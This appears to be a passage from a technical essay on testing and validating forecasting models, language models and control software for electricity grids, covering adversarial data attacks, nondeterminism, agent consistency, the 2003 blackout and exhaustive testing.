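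Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, modeled an attacker and traced the attack's effects through to the grid. They simulated a local network of 123 buses recovering from a blackout as four separate microgrids. A neural network forecast the load from the previous 72 hours of load and weather, and a planning program used the forecast to decide what to reconnect at each stage. The attacker altered only the few weather values that most influenced the forecast. The researchers then checked whether the plan would work under the true load.

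| Microgrid | Fewest altered values that caused a failure | Share of load not restored | Error in total load at the failed stage, with eight altered values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No failure | 0% | – |
| 2 | 6 | 21.6% | 9 kW in 3,013 kW (0.3%) |
| 3 | 8 | 1.2% | 6 kW in 1,475 kW (0.4%) |
| 4 | 4 | 81.0% | 22 kW in 2,844 kW (0.8%) |

Altering eight well-chosen values caused a failure in microgrid 3, while a standard attack that altered 72 values did not. The forecaster was sensitive mainly to a few inputs.

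The attacker in this study is plausible in some respects. Weather data often come from outside suppliers over public networks, and the attacker need not know how the forecaster works. The attacker can estimate which weather values matter by running the forecaster twice for each one, with the value slightly raised and then slightly lowered. But the attacker must be able to run the forecaster as well as control the weather feed. The researchers also limited the size of each change but did not give the number, so a reader cannot judge whether an operator would have noticed.

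The last column of the table suggests another explanation for the failures. Errors of less than 1% were enough to cause them because the simulated generators could raise their output only slightly between stages. In microgrid 4, an error of 21 kW did no harm at the first stage, where that restriction did not apply. Load forecasts are often off by more than 1% even without an attack, as the French additive model's were before the lockdown, and a small area's load is usually harder to forecast than a whole country's. A restoration plan with so little margin would be fragile with any forecaster, so the study is better evidence about the plan than about neural networks.

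A manipulated forecast can do much less damage when there is more margin. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) gave an attacker full access to a neural network that forecasts German electricity prices. A simulated factory used the forecasts to move production to the cheapest hours, which saved between 3.2% and 8.3% of its electricity costs when there was no attack, depending on its spare capacity. When the researchers kept the attacker's changes small enough that they thought a person would overlook them, the factory kept about 90% of the saving.

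One attack pushed the price forecast as far from its original value as possible, and another tried to turn the day's price curve upside down. The first produced forecast errors two to three times as large but cost the factory less, because it tended to raise or lower all the prices together, which left the cheapest hours where they were. A tester who measured only the forecast error would have wrongly ranked the first attack as more harmful.

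In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested 11 industrial anomaly detectors on a simulated chemical process and on recordings from a real liquid-sodium facility. Blakely added disturbances designed to resemble cyber attacks, such as a slowly drifting sensor. At the second of four severity levels, the disturbances stayed within each sensor's permitted range, so a simple limit alarm would not respond. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, classical statistical detectors caught every instance of six of the seven disturbances on the simulator, while the neural detectors caught at least 89% of instances for only two. Detection rates fell unevenly on the real facility's data, and the neural detectors had the lowest rates. The simulated attacker knows the process but does not adapt the disturbances to a particular detector, so an attacker who did could evade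 detection more often.

Ordinary sensor faults can expose the same kind of sensitivity. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) tested linear and neural forecasters on four data sets, including measurements from a wind turbine and an electricity transformer, with drifting, noisy, stuck or missing readings. Some models that were among the most accurate on clean data became much less accurate, and the models could rank differently under the worst fault than on clean data. Average error on clean data measures accuracy only at the recorded inputs, but a faulty sensor gives the model different inputs.

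### Small errors that grow over time

The spike is dangerous because a single calculation has a very steep slope. A model with a gentle slope in every calculation can also become unpredictable when each output becomes the next input.

The standard example is the map that takes x to 4x(1 − x), for x between 0 and 1. The map is smooth and its slope is never steeper than 4, so two starting values that differ by 10⁻¹⁰ give results that differ by at most about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ after one step. After that, the difference roughly doubles at each step, on average. It is about 10⁻⁷ after 10 steps, 10⁻⁴ after 20 and 0.1 after 30. After about 33 steps, it is comparable to the whole range of x, and the two sequences no longer resemble each other.

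Writing x as sin²θ shows where the doubling comes from. Since 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²2θ, each step doubles the angle and any error in it. The map stretches the interval and folds it back on itself, much as the layers of a deep network can.

Every step is deterministic, yet nobody can forecast the 40th value from a measurement accurate to ten decimal places. A sensor 1,000 times as accurate would extend the forecast by only about ten steps. This behaviour is called chaos, but some things remain predictable. The values always stay between 0 and 1, and from almost any starting point about half of them are above 0.5 in the long run.

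Linear models can have feedback too. To forecast several days ahead, the transformer program must use its own forecast as the next day's P. The coefficient of P is 0.5, so an error of 8 MW on the first day contributes 4 MW on the second, 2 MW on the third and 1 MW on the fourth. If the coefficient were 1.5, the error would grow by half each day, and an engineer could tell that from the formula before running the program. In a non-linear model, the number that multiplies the error each day depends on the current state, so errors may shrink in some conditions and grow in others.

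The same thing can happen when a model controls a physical process, because each output changes the state of the plant, which determines the next input. Suppose a model adjusts a pump once a minute to keep a water tank at its target level. If the level is up to 10 cm off, the model corrects half of the deviation. For each further centimetre, it adds 4 cm of correction.

If the level starts 16 cm too high, the correction is 5 + 24 = 29 cm, which leaves it 13 cm too low. The next correction is 17 cm, which leaves it 4 cm too high, after which the deviation halves every minute. If the level starts 18 cm too high, the correction is 37 cm, which leaves it 19 cm too low. The next deviations are 22 cm and 31 cm, and they keep growing until the pump reaches its limit or the tank overflows. Starting deviations below 17.5 cm shrink, and those above it grow. This is instability rather than chaos, but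 both come from the repeated effect of a slope.

Checking the pump model's outputs one at a time would not reveal the problem, because every correction goes in the right direction. Replaying old records would not reveal it either, because a different controller produced them and they contain none of the large swings the new model causes. The tester has to connect the model to a simulation of the tank, start it from disturbances of many sizes and let it run for a long time, and the reliability of the results depends on how accurate the simulation is.

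Most control loops are not chaotic. Engineers generally use feedback to shrink errors, and a large tank or a heavy turbine also responds slowly enough to smooth out brief mistakes. But this stability depends on both the model and the plant, so a model that has worked well in one plant may cause oscillations in another.

### Non-linear models that are easy to bound

Many non-linear models change far more gradually than the spike. Some are smooth, with a known limit on how sharply they bend. The curve 60 − 2T + 0.06T², used earlier for a town that heats in winter and cools in summer, has a slope between −2 and +2.8 MW per degree from 0 to 40 °C. If a tester runs it at every whole degree, no forecast in between can differ from the nearest tested one by more than 1.4 MW. Because the curve bends so gradually, a straight line drawn between neighbouring results is never wrong by more than 0.015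 MW.

Other models are monotonic, which means that raising an input can move the output in only one direction. The transformer formula gives forecasts 0.48 MW apart at 20.0 °C and 20.4 °C. A monotonic network that passes both tests must stay between those two values at temperatures in between, so it cannot produce a 30 MW spike there. Monotonicity also makes it easier to test combinations of inputs, such as a hot day after a busy day. If the forecast can only rise with temperature and previous load and only fall with solar output, one run at 40 °C, 80 MW and no sun gives the highest forecast, including the extra 45 MW.

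Tests cannot establish that a model is monotonic, so the tester has to know this from another source. One way to guarantee it is to train a ReLU network without negative weights and reverse the sign of any input, such as solar output, that should lower the forecast. Such a network could not contain the spike, which needs its factor of −2. The restriction does not suit a town whose load rises in both cold and hot weather, unless the engineers split temperature at two thresholds, as they can for a linear formula.

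A third group of models is small enough to examine completely. One can find the four pieces of the spike function with pencil and paper. For larger ReLU networks, *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) introduced a method for listing every linear region by computer.

This approach eventually becomes impractical as networks get larger, and engineers then have to use limits that they can calculate but that may be far too cautious. For the spike function, the quickest limit on the slope is the sum of the sizes of the three factors, (1 + 2 + 1)/0.004 = 1,000, although the true maximum is 250. Applied to the 101 passed tests, a slope of 1,000 would allow a hidden error of 5, five times the height of the actual spike. Khedher and colleagues report that one method of calculating such limits becomes less precise as the number of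 layers increases. Tighter limits can be proved for some networks, but this takes more computation.

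## Where does randomness come from, and can it be removed?

The networks in the previous section were all deterministic, so a tester who found the 30 MW spike could run the same input again and get the same error. With a stochastic model, the error may not appear on the second run, and the tester then has to work out whether the fault lies in the model, the test or the computer.

Some randomness is deliberate. Most of the rest comes from unrecorded factors that affect the output, such as how busy a server was at the time. Engineers can remove much of both kinds, but this usually makes the system slower, less flexible or more demanding of memory.

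### Random choice of words

Suppose a control room uses a language model to summarise its alarm log. At one point the model assigns a probability of 60% to "overload" as the next word, 30% to "fault" and 10% to "trip". A program that samples from these probabilities will write "fault" in about three runs out of ten.

Most such programs have a setting called temperature. The program raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, which turns 60, 30 and 10% into about 78, 20 and 2%. As the temperature approaches zero, the top word's probability approaches 100%, so at a setting of zero, programs always take the most probable word, a method called greedy decoding.

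Greedy decoding takes no extra computing time, but it isn't always available. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that users cannot set the temperature of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Some models may also be most accurate at a temperature above zero.

Another option is to keep the randomness and make it repeatable. A computer's random numbers usually come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Recording the seed suits programs in which the randomness is useful, such as a forecast that simulates many possible days. But the seed reproduces only the random draws, so a rounding error elsewhere in the calculation can still change the output. Suppose a program draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes "overload" if the number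 is below that word's probability, 0.600. A draw of 0.597 gives "overload". If a rounding error lowers the probability to 0.595, the same draw gives "fault".

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers round most of their arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits might add loads of 1,230 kW, 4 kW and 4 kW. If it starts with the large load, it gets 1,230 + 4 = 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230. Adding the second 4 kW gives the same result, so the total is 1,230 kW. If it adds the two small loads first, it gets 8 kW, and 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240 kW.

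Real computers keep more digits, but a language model performs billions of additions. Many models run in the BF16 format, which keeps only two or three significant digits and stores 1.00012 as 1. FP32, an older format that takes twice the memory, keeps about seven.

Greedy decoding can turn a tiny difference into a different word when two candidates are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model answered the same question on two computer setups. In one, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the two answers can diverge as two nearby starting values do in the chaotic map.

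The researchers ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups, which combined two types of graphics processor (GPU), two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes (the number of requests handled together). These results are for one small reasoning model on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME'24 and MATH500. FP16 is another 16-bit format that keeps slightly more digits than BF16.

| Number format | Spread in accuracy, AIME'24 | Spread in accuracy, MATH500 | Spread in answer length, AIME'24 |
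|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 points | 1.04 points | 9,190 tokens |
| FP16 | 5.74 points | 1.12 points | 5,990 tokens |
| FP32 | 0 | 0.12 points | 0 |

The spreads are standard deviations across the 12 setups, and tokens are words or word fragments. The 9.15-point spread on AIME'24 amounts to fewer than three answers, because the set has only 30 problems. Accuracy on the larger MATH500 set was much steadier, although over 90% of its answers in BF16 differed somewhere between setups, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Control rooms act on individual answers, which can vary a great deal even when the average score is steady.

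FP32 roughly doubles both memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise that stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. Extra digits make a changed word less likely but can't rule it out, because the order of addition still varies.

### Server load and parallel timing

A GPU splits its work among many cores that run at the same time. Yuan and colleagues give the common explanation that the order of addition varies because the cores finish in an unpredictable sequence and the GPU adds up their results as they arrive.

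*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, disputes this. The company repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got results that were identical down to the last bit. The results of some GPU operations do depend on which core finishes first, but language models hardly ever need those operations when producing text.

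The company attributes most of the variation to batch size, the number of user requests a server handles together, which changes from moment to moment. When the server is busy, each core can do one request's addition from beginning to end. When it is quiet, the software avoids leaving cores idle by splitting one request's addition among several of them and then combining the parts. In the three-digit example, a busy server might add 1,230 + 4 + 4 in sequence and get 1,230, while a quiet one might add the two small loads on a second core before combining the parts and get 1,240.

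To measure the effect, the company sent a model with 235 billion adjustable weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", a harmless difference because both are true.

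The remedy is to split each sum in the same way whatever the batch size. The company rewrote the three kinds of operation that involve long sums, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first version of the remedy. Improving one operation cut this to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than the standard software, though the company had not tried hard to optimise it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, adopted the method.

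The two explanations can be reconciled. Yuan and colleagues compared setups that differed in batch size and hardware, and both change how the software divides a sum, regardless of the timing of the cores.

In one sense the server was deterministic, because the same set of requests arriving together always produces the same answers. But each user knows only their own request, so the other users' requests are a hidden input, like the stored load missing from the engineer's log in the transformer example.

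*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that results from the batch-invariant software still depend on the type of GPU, so a utility that replaces a failed GPU with a newer type may get different answers from the same model. A utility that rents a model over the internet can't install this software and has to rely on the vendor. One that runs its own model and sends one request at a time avoids most of the variation in batch size but leaves much of the hardware idle.

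### Changes to the model itself

Training a neural network also involves random numbers, which typically set the starting weights and the order in which the program reads the data. If the utility trains its load forecaster twice with different random seeds, it gets two different networks. Both might be wrong by 2% on average, but for a sunless 40 °C day after a busy day, one might forecast 104 MW and the other 111 MW, particularly if the training data contain no such day.

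Each network can be fully deterministic once its weights are frozen. The test results apply only to the weights file the testers used, so the utility should keep that file and treat any retrained network as a new model. The utility can confirm that the plant has the same file by calculating its hash there and comparing it with the testers' hash.

Engineers can also try to make training repeatable by fixing the seed, the data order and the hardware. This can require more computation because training, unlike generating text, uses some operations whose results depend on which core finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab mentions a widely used version of one such operation that avoids the problem but needs 40% more arithmetic. A repeatable training run also always produces the same network, which may be worse than one trained with a different seed. The utility learns more by training several networks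 with different seeds, because large disagreements between them identify inputs for which the training data do not determine the answer.

A model that keeps learning in service can change even if it uses no random numbers, as the transformer program does when it refits its coefficients every night. Freezing the model makes it repeatable again but gives up the benefits of updating, which were large for the French load model during lockdown. As a compromise, engineers can save a numbered copy of the coefficients every night so that they can reproduce any past forecast. Each night's version still needs its own checks before use.

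If a utility uses a model on a vendor's server, the vendor may also change the outputs by replacing the weights, the hidden instructions or the hardware without changing the model's name. This looks like randomness to the utility, except that the outputs shift on a particular day and don't shift back. A contract can require the vendor to keep a fixed version available and to announce changes. The utility can also send the same few hundred test requests every morning and compare the answers with earlier ones. The utility has the most control if it runs its own copy, but then it has to buy the hardware and install security fixes itself.

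### What one passed test means

A deterministic model that passes a test will produce the same output for that input as long as the model, its internal state and the execution stay the same, so repeating the test under those conditions adds no information.

A stochastic model may pass a test and fail the same test the next time. Suppose it gives a dangerously wrong answer to a particular input once in 1,000 runs. If a tester tries that input 100 times and the runs are independent, the chance that the model passes every time is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, so the tester has only about a 9.5% chance of finding the error. If the model then handles that input 10,000 times a day, it will make about ten such errors daily.

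The Feynman experiment provides a real case. If the eight "New York City" answers in 1,000 reflect the true rate, 100 repeats would miss that version altogether about 45% of the time. (How many runs a tester needs before claiming a given reliability is the subject of a later section.)

The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble the runs in service. If a tester sends all 100 repeats at midnight, the server may be quiet every time. During a storm, when many control rooms send requests at once, the batches are larger, and the model may choose differently between two words that are nearly tied. An error caused this way might never appear at midnight, however many repeats the tester runs. Tests of a shared server should therefore cover different levels of load, just as tests of the transformer program should cover different temperatures.

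### Run-to-run consistency in AI agents

Agents take a series of actions, so their runs have more opportunities to diverge. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that agents operating a computer can succeed at a task and then fail when they repeat it. It attributes this to random events during execution, ambiguous instructions and variation in the agent's own behaviour. Greedy decoding would not remove the first two causes, because they arise outside the model.

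Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on 165 general assistant tasks, such as looking up information on the web, and 26 customer service tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on a task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

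Consistency was low for all the models, and newer models did not reliably do better on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can find more ways to solve a task, so their runs can vary more. The agents also tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. The order may not matter when booking a flight, but in a substation, both earthing and disconnecting a line can be part of the job, and an agent that earths the line first causes a short circuit.

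A more recent measurement is much more favourable. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 tasks from OSWorld, a set of tests in which an agent operates ordinary computer programs. The second column shows the values calculated from these results with the Princeton formula.

| Successful runs out of five | Consistency score | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 42 |
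| 4 | 0.36 | 2 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.04 to 0.36 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 6 |

The average score is 0.97. In a second configuration with faster input and output, 45 of the 50 tasks gave the same result every time, for an average of 0.94. Low consistency is therefore not inevitable in language-model agents. But the two studies used different tasks as well as different models, so we can't attribute the better result to the newer model alone. Five runs can also miss occasional failures, since an agent that fails a task once in 20 attempts has a 77% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

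The bottom row shows that a high consistency score does not mean the agent succeeded. The agent failed those six tasks every time, so the formula gives it the maximum consistency score.

### The alarm failure of August 2003

Conventional software can also be non-deterministic, although people sometimes assume otherwise when they contrast it with AI. Non-deterministic software behaviour contributed to the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada.

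FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, monitored its grid with GE's XA/21 system. The system contained no machine learning and used no random numbers to decide when to raise an alarm. Shortly after 14:14, its alarm software stopped working without warning the operators. The server running it failed at 14:41. A backup took over, received the stalled alarm program, and failed 13 minutes later. Technical staff restarted the main server at 15:08, and its diagnostics showed every process running, but the alarms were still frozen.

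Three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down between 15:05 and 15:41. The operators received no alarms about them and discounted telephone calls from neighbouring companies because their own screens showed nothing wrong. At about 15:42, they realised that the alarms had failed. Less than half an hour later, the loss of another line started the cascade.

GE's engineers took about eight weeks to find the cause, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). It was a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the relative timing of two processes. Suppose two processes each add one to a count of active alarms that stands at 5. If one finishes before the other starts, the count becomes 7. If both read the 5 before either writes its result, both write 6 and one alarm is not counted. In XA/21, two processes wrote to the same data at the same time and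 corrupted it, which sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

The window for this collision lasted only milliseconds, so with ordinary timing the same alarms would almost always have gone through without trouble. The software was stochastic by the definition used here, because the same recorded input could lead to a working alarm system or a frozen one. To reproduce the failure, the engineers had to control the timing as well as the input, which they did by inserting delays into the program while feeding it alarms. The output depended on timing that the logs did not record, just as the language model's output depended on unrecorded server load.

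This makes the fault harder to find than the one in the UK flight-planning software, which failed every time it received the same plan. GE's manager of commercial solutions told The Register that the system had run for over three million hours at customers' sites without triggering the bug, and that he doubted more testing would have revealed it. A laboratory running one copy day and night would need more than 340 years to match those hours. But this is the vendor's own account, and testers can do more than run the program for longer. They can insert delays before a failure as well as after one, and they can use a model checker to search every order in which two processes might take their steps. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, told The Register that makers of critical systems were neglecting existing research on building robust software.

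The race condition was only one cause of the blackout. The final report of the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), attributes the event to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. FirstEnergy had let the trees grow too tall, and its system had no function to warn operators when the alarms stopped. A simple check for this would have worked whatever caused the failure and however rare it was.

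Conventional software can be deterministic, but engineers have to design it that way. They can let only one process at a time change shared data, or run every task in a fixed order on a fixed schedule. Some regulators require determinism, and Rabanser and colleagues note that the FAA does so for flight-critical software.

### What repeatability is good for

Repeatability makes faults easier to diagnose, since an engineer who can trigger a failure at will can change one thing at a time until it stops. It also helps with audits. If an operator disconnected a district on a model's recommendation, an investigator can run the logged input through the saved model and check whether it produces the same recommendation.

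The third use is regression testing, in which engineers rerun old tests after an update to see whether anything has changed. Any difference in a deterministic model's output is a real change, but a stochastic model may drop from 97 passes in 100 to 94 by chance, and engineers need many more runs to tell whether it has become worse.

Removing randomness doesn't make the output correct. The network with the hidden spike repeats its error every time. Greedy decoding can also hide a model's uncertainty. For example, if a language model gives a 60% probability to "open the valve" and 40% to "close the valve", it recommends opening the valve on every run at temperature zero, and an operator may mistake this consistency for confidence. If the operator instead samples five answers at a temperature of 1, there is a 91% chance that at least one will differ from the others, which gives the operator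 a reason to check before acting.

Repeatable output on one input is also weak evidence of how a model will respond to another. Rabanser and colleagues gave their agents five rewordings of each task with the same meaning, and some models were much more sensitive to the wording than others. Temperature zero and batch-invariant software make the answer to "stop pump 3" the same every time, but they do not reduce this sensitivity. "Shut down pump 3" is a different input, so the tester has to try it separately.

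## Can every combination of inputs be tested?

A tester can run every combination of inputs if the model has few inputs, each with a limited number of values, and little or no memory. The transformer formula meets these conditions. A small neural network doing the same job would too, because the number of cases depends on the model's inputs, not on how it processes them. Models that read long histories, images or text have too many possible inputs for any computer to test them all.

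### Counting the cases

If the transformer program accepts only whole numbers, the temperature has 41 possible values (0 to 40 °C), the previous day's load has 61 (20 to 80 MW) and solar output has 16 (0 to 15 MW). That makes 41 × 61 × 16 = 40,016 combinations, and a computer that runs a million tests a second would finish them in 0.04 seconds. If the instruments read to a tenth of a unit, there are 401 × 601 × 151 combinations, or about 36 million, which would take about 36 seconds.

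Extra inputs add cases much faster than extra precision does. Suppose the utility switches to a model that reads all three quantities for each of the past 24 hours, still in whole numbers. Each hour has 40,016 possible combinations, so the whole input has 40,016²⁴, or about 10¹¹⁰, which is far more than the estimated 10⁸⁰ or so atoms in the observable universe.

Programs often store each input as a 32-bit number, which has 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible values. At a million tests a second, testing every value of one input takes about 72 minutes, and testing every pair of values for two inputs takes about 585,000 years. A million computers working together could test the two inputs in seven months, but a third input would raise that to 2.5 billion years.

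Sensors usually supply fewer values than the program could store. A 12-bit sensor has 4,096 possible values, so three of them give about 69 billion combinations, which take 19 hours to test at a million per second. A neural network that reads only those three sensors and has no memory could be fully tested in a day. With a larger network, each test would take longer, but the number of combinations would stay the same. Adding a fourth sensor would increase the total time to about nine years. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens.

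Memory also adds cases to test. The transformer's cooling-fan controller reads the oil temperature, say from 0 to 120 °C in whole degrees, and a switch with two positions, which gives 242 combinations. It must also store whether the fan is running, because a running fan stops only when the oil falls below 70 °C. If the tester can set that memory directly, this doubles the number of cases to 484.

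If the tester can't see or set the controller's internal state, they can reach a given state only by feeding in a sequence of inputs. There are 58,564 sequences of two inputs, 14 million of three and about 7 × 10²³ of ten. Without knowing how many states the controller has, the tester can't tell how long the sequences need to be. For example, if a counter overflows on the 1,000th start, no test with fewer starts will reveal the fault.

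### Grids for continuous inputs

A continuous input can take infinitely many values, but a tester can cover its whole range with a finite number of tests if they know how fast, at most, the output changes with the input.

Each of a model's n inputs can be scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the output then never changes by more than L times the largest change in any one input, a single test gives the output to within a tolerance e for every combination in which each input differs from its tested value by at most e/L. These combinations fill a cell of width 2e/L centred on the tested one. It takes L/(2e) cells to span the range of one input, so covering every combination of n inputs takes (L/(2e))ⁿ tests.

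With a bound of 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, r is 0.01 and each cell is 0.02 wide, so each input needs 50 points.

| Number of inputs | Test points | Time at a million tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Far below a second |
| 3 | 125,000 | An eighth of a second |
| 5 | 312.5 million | 5 minutes |
| 10 | About 10¹⁷ | About 3,100 years |

These figures depend on what the bound means. If engineers know only that each input on its own can change the output at a rate of up to 10, the effects of three inputs may add up. The grid then needs 150 points per input, or about 3.4 million points for three inputs.

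The calculation also covers only the model's output, but the right answer changes within a cell too. If the right answer can also change at a rate of up to 10, the model's error, which is the difference between the two, can change at a rate of up to 20. Each input then needs twice as many points, which multiplies the total for ten inputs by 1,024.

The proof is invalid if the function's slope can exceed the assumed bound. The spike function from the section on non-linearity has a slope of 250, so a tester who assumed a maximum of 10 could run all 50 points, miss the spike and claim a false proof. The bound has to be derived from the network's weights, not from passed tests. If it is four times the true maximum, the grid has 64 times as many points as necessary for three inputs and about a million times as many for ten. Mathematical methods that check a whole region at once can sometimes replace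 the grid.

### What a complete test proves

A complete test covers every possible input, so the tester does not have to assume anything about what happens between test points. A neural network that gives the specified output in all 40,016 cases is as well verified on those inputs as the one-line formula.

Testing every combination of inputs validates a model only if the model is deterministic and the tests cover every internal state and sequence that can affect the output. The plant must also run the same software that was tested, on equivalent hardware. Even a complete test of the 2018 flight-planning software at NATS could not have validated the version that the supplier rewrote in 2021. Finally, the testers need an oracle, meaning a source that gives the correct output for every case.

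The oracle is often the hardest part of testing. To verify the transformer program's arithmetic, a second programmer can write another version from the same specification and compare the two. But if both programmers misread a sentence in the same way, both programs will give the same wrong answer. The only oracle for the forecasts is the meter, which supplies one case a day. Collecting all 40,016 combinations would take almost 110 years, even if none repeated. An engineer would need over 3,300 hours to judge that many alarm-log summaries at five minutes each.

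Engineers can automate some of this. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), discusses using a formal model, a precise mathematical description of what the software should do, to work out the expected result of each test. Someone still has to check that the description is correct. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists ways to find faults without a conventional oracle among its research areas in *Our Research Program*. A crash, for instance, is a fault whatever the right answer was. A tester who knows that more sunshine should lower the transformer forecast will notice if a program adds 0.8S instead of subtracting it, but the same check would not catch a temperature coefficient of 1.3 in place of 1.2.

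Even a complete test with a perfect oracle only checks the program against its specification, so it can't detect an error in the specification itself. The transformer program would have passed all 40,016 tests on the day the electric-bus depot opened and still forecast 12 MW too little.

The test also covers only the range someone chose. A broken thermometer may report −40 °C or 999 °C, and the program is supposed to reject both. If each input arrives as a 16-bit number, there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations, counting both valid and invalid values, and testing them all would take nine years. In practice, testers can test every combination within the valid range but only examples outside it.

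Running each input once doesn't fully test a stochastic model. If every answer has a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, a single pass through the 40,016 cases will produce about 40 wrong answers, which will alert the tester to a problem. If only one input has that fault, a single pass will almost certainly miss it. Running every input 1,000 times takes 40 million runs and still has a 37% chance of missing it.

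### Where regulators accept complete testing

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts complete testing as one answer to common-cause failure, in which several redundant systems, usually identical, fail together from a shared cause. (The main and backup flight-planning systems at NATS failed in this way.) Its criteria are in *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the staff who review digital control systems for nuclear plants. If the testing meets them, the reviewer can set aside the possibility of such a failure from a hidden design defect. The tests have to include:

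- every possible combination of inputs and every possible sequence of them, except for unused inputs that the system can force to a safe state;
- every combination over the full operating range of any analog inputs, including defined readings above and below that range;
- every logic path the program can execute, and every transition between its modes of operation;
- a check of all outputs against expected results prepared in advance, for every case.

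The tested system must also accurately represent the one the plant will install, and the results must account for the system acting when it should not.

A simple pressure trip could meet these criteria. Suppose three sensors each signal whether the pressure is too high, and the device shuts down the reactor if at least two of them do. The sensors have eight possible combinations of signals. If the shutdown stays in force until an operator presses a reset button, the device has four on/off inputs and two states, which makes 32 cases. An engineer can list the expected output for every case on one page and move through the states in every order.

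According to NRC guidance, digital control systems "cannot be fully tested", apart from a few relatively simple designs. Applicants can use other methods instead, such as adding a second system built to a different design.

Nuclear Automation Engineering (2020), commenting on a draft, objected to the requirement for analog inputs because an analog input has infinitely many test points and infinitely many upward and downward changes from any steady value. It argued that no finite set of tests could support a deterministic assessment of the most safety-critical systems. The 2024 criteria still call for testing every combination over the whole range and give no step size.

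The first half of that objection is weaker for a digital system, because the software receives only the values its converter can produce, and a 12-bit converter can produce 4,096. The second half is stronger, because one such input can jump from any value to any other, which gives 16.8 million possible steps, and the criteria set no limit on the length of a sequence. Taken literally, the criteria can be met only where engineers know that past inputs stop affecting the system after a while, or where they can set every internal state directly.

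Aviation regulators use a related idea to decide how much evidence a custom chip needs. The industry standard DO-254, published in 2000, classifies airborne electronic hardware as simple or complex. Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) quotes the standard's definition in *Section 2 Chapter 13*. Hardware is simple only if "a comprehensive combination of deterministic tests and analyses" can ensure it works correctly under all foreseeable operating conditions.

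The US Federal Aviation Administration has since tightened this. Under *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022), a chip counts as simple only if a technical assessment of its design content supports the view that such tests and analyses are possible. Assessors consider how many functions and interfaces the chip has, how simple they are, how independent its parts are, and how many clocks, states and state transitions it has. A device made entirely of simple items may still be complex. EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* has the same wording for Europe.

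A companion document, the FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Electronic Hardware Design Assurance* (2022), explains that under the original definition a chip with complex functions could in theory have counted as simple if a tool had verified it exhaustively. Under the revised definition, it counts as complex, whatever the verification method. A chip that ran the three-sensor network would probably count as complex too, even after 69 billion successful tests. Developers can still use complex chips, but they have to follow a fuller development process and document much more of it.

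### Covering every combination of a few factors

When a complete test is impossible, testers can use combinatorial testing. They choose a number t, such as two or three, and run a set of tests in which every combination of values of any t inputs (or "factors") appears at least once. This set is called a covering array.

Suppose a tester describes each day for the transformer by three yes-or-no factors. Testing every combination requires eight cases, but pairwise testing (t = 2) requires only four.

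| Test | Hot? | Busy previous day? | Overcast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. Test 4 would expose the ReLU unit described earlier that adds as much as 45 MW on hot days after busy ones. However, no test covers a hot, overcast day after a busy one, when the forecast is highest, so the tests would miss a fault that needs all three conditions.

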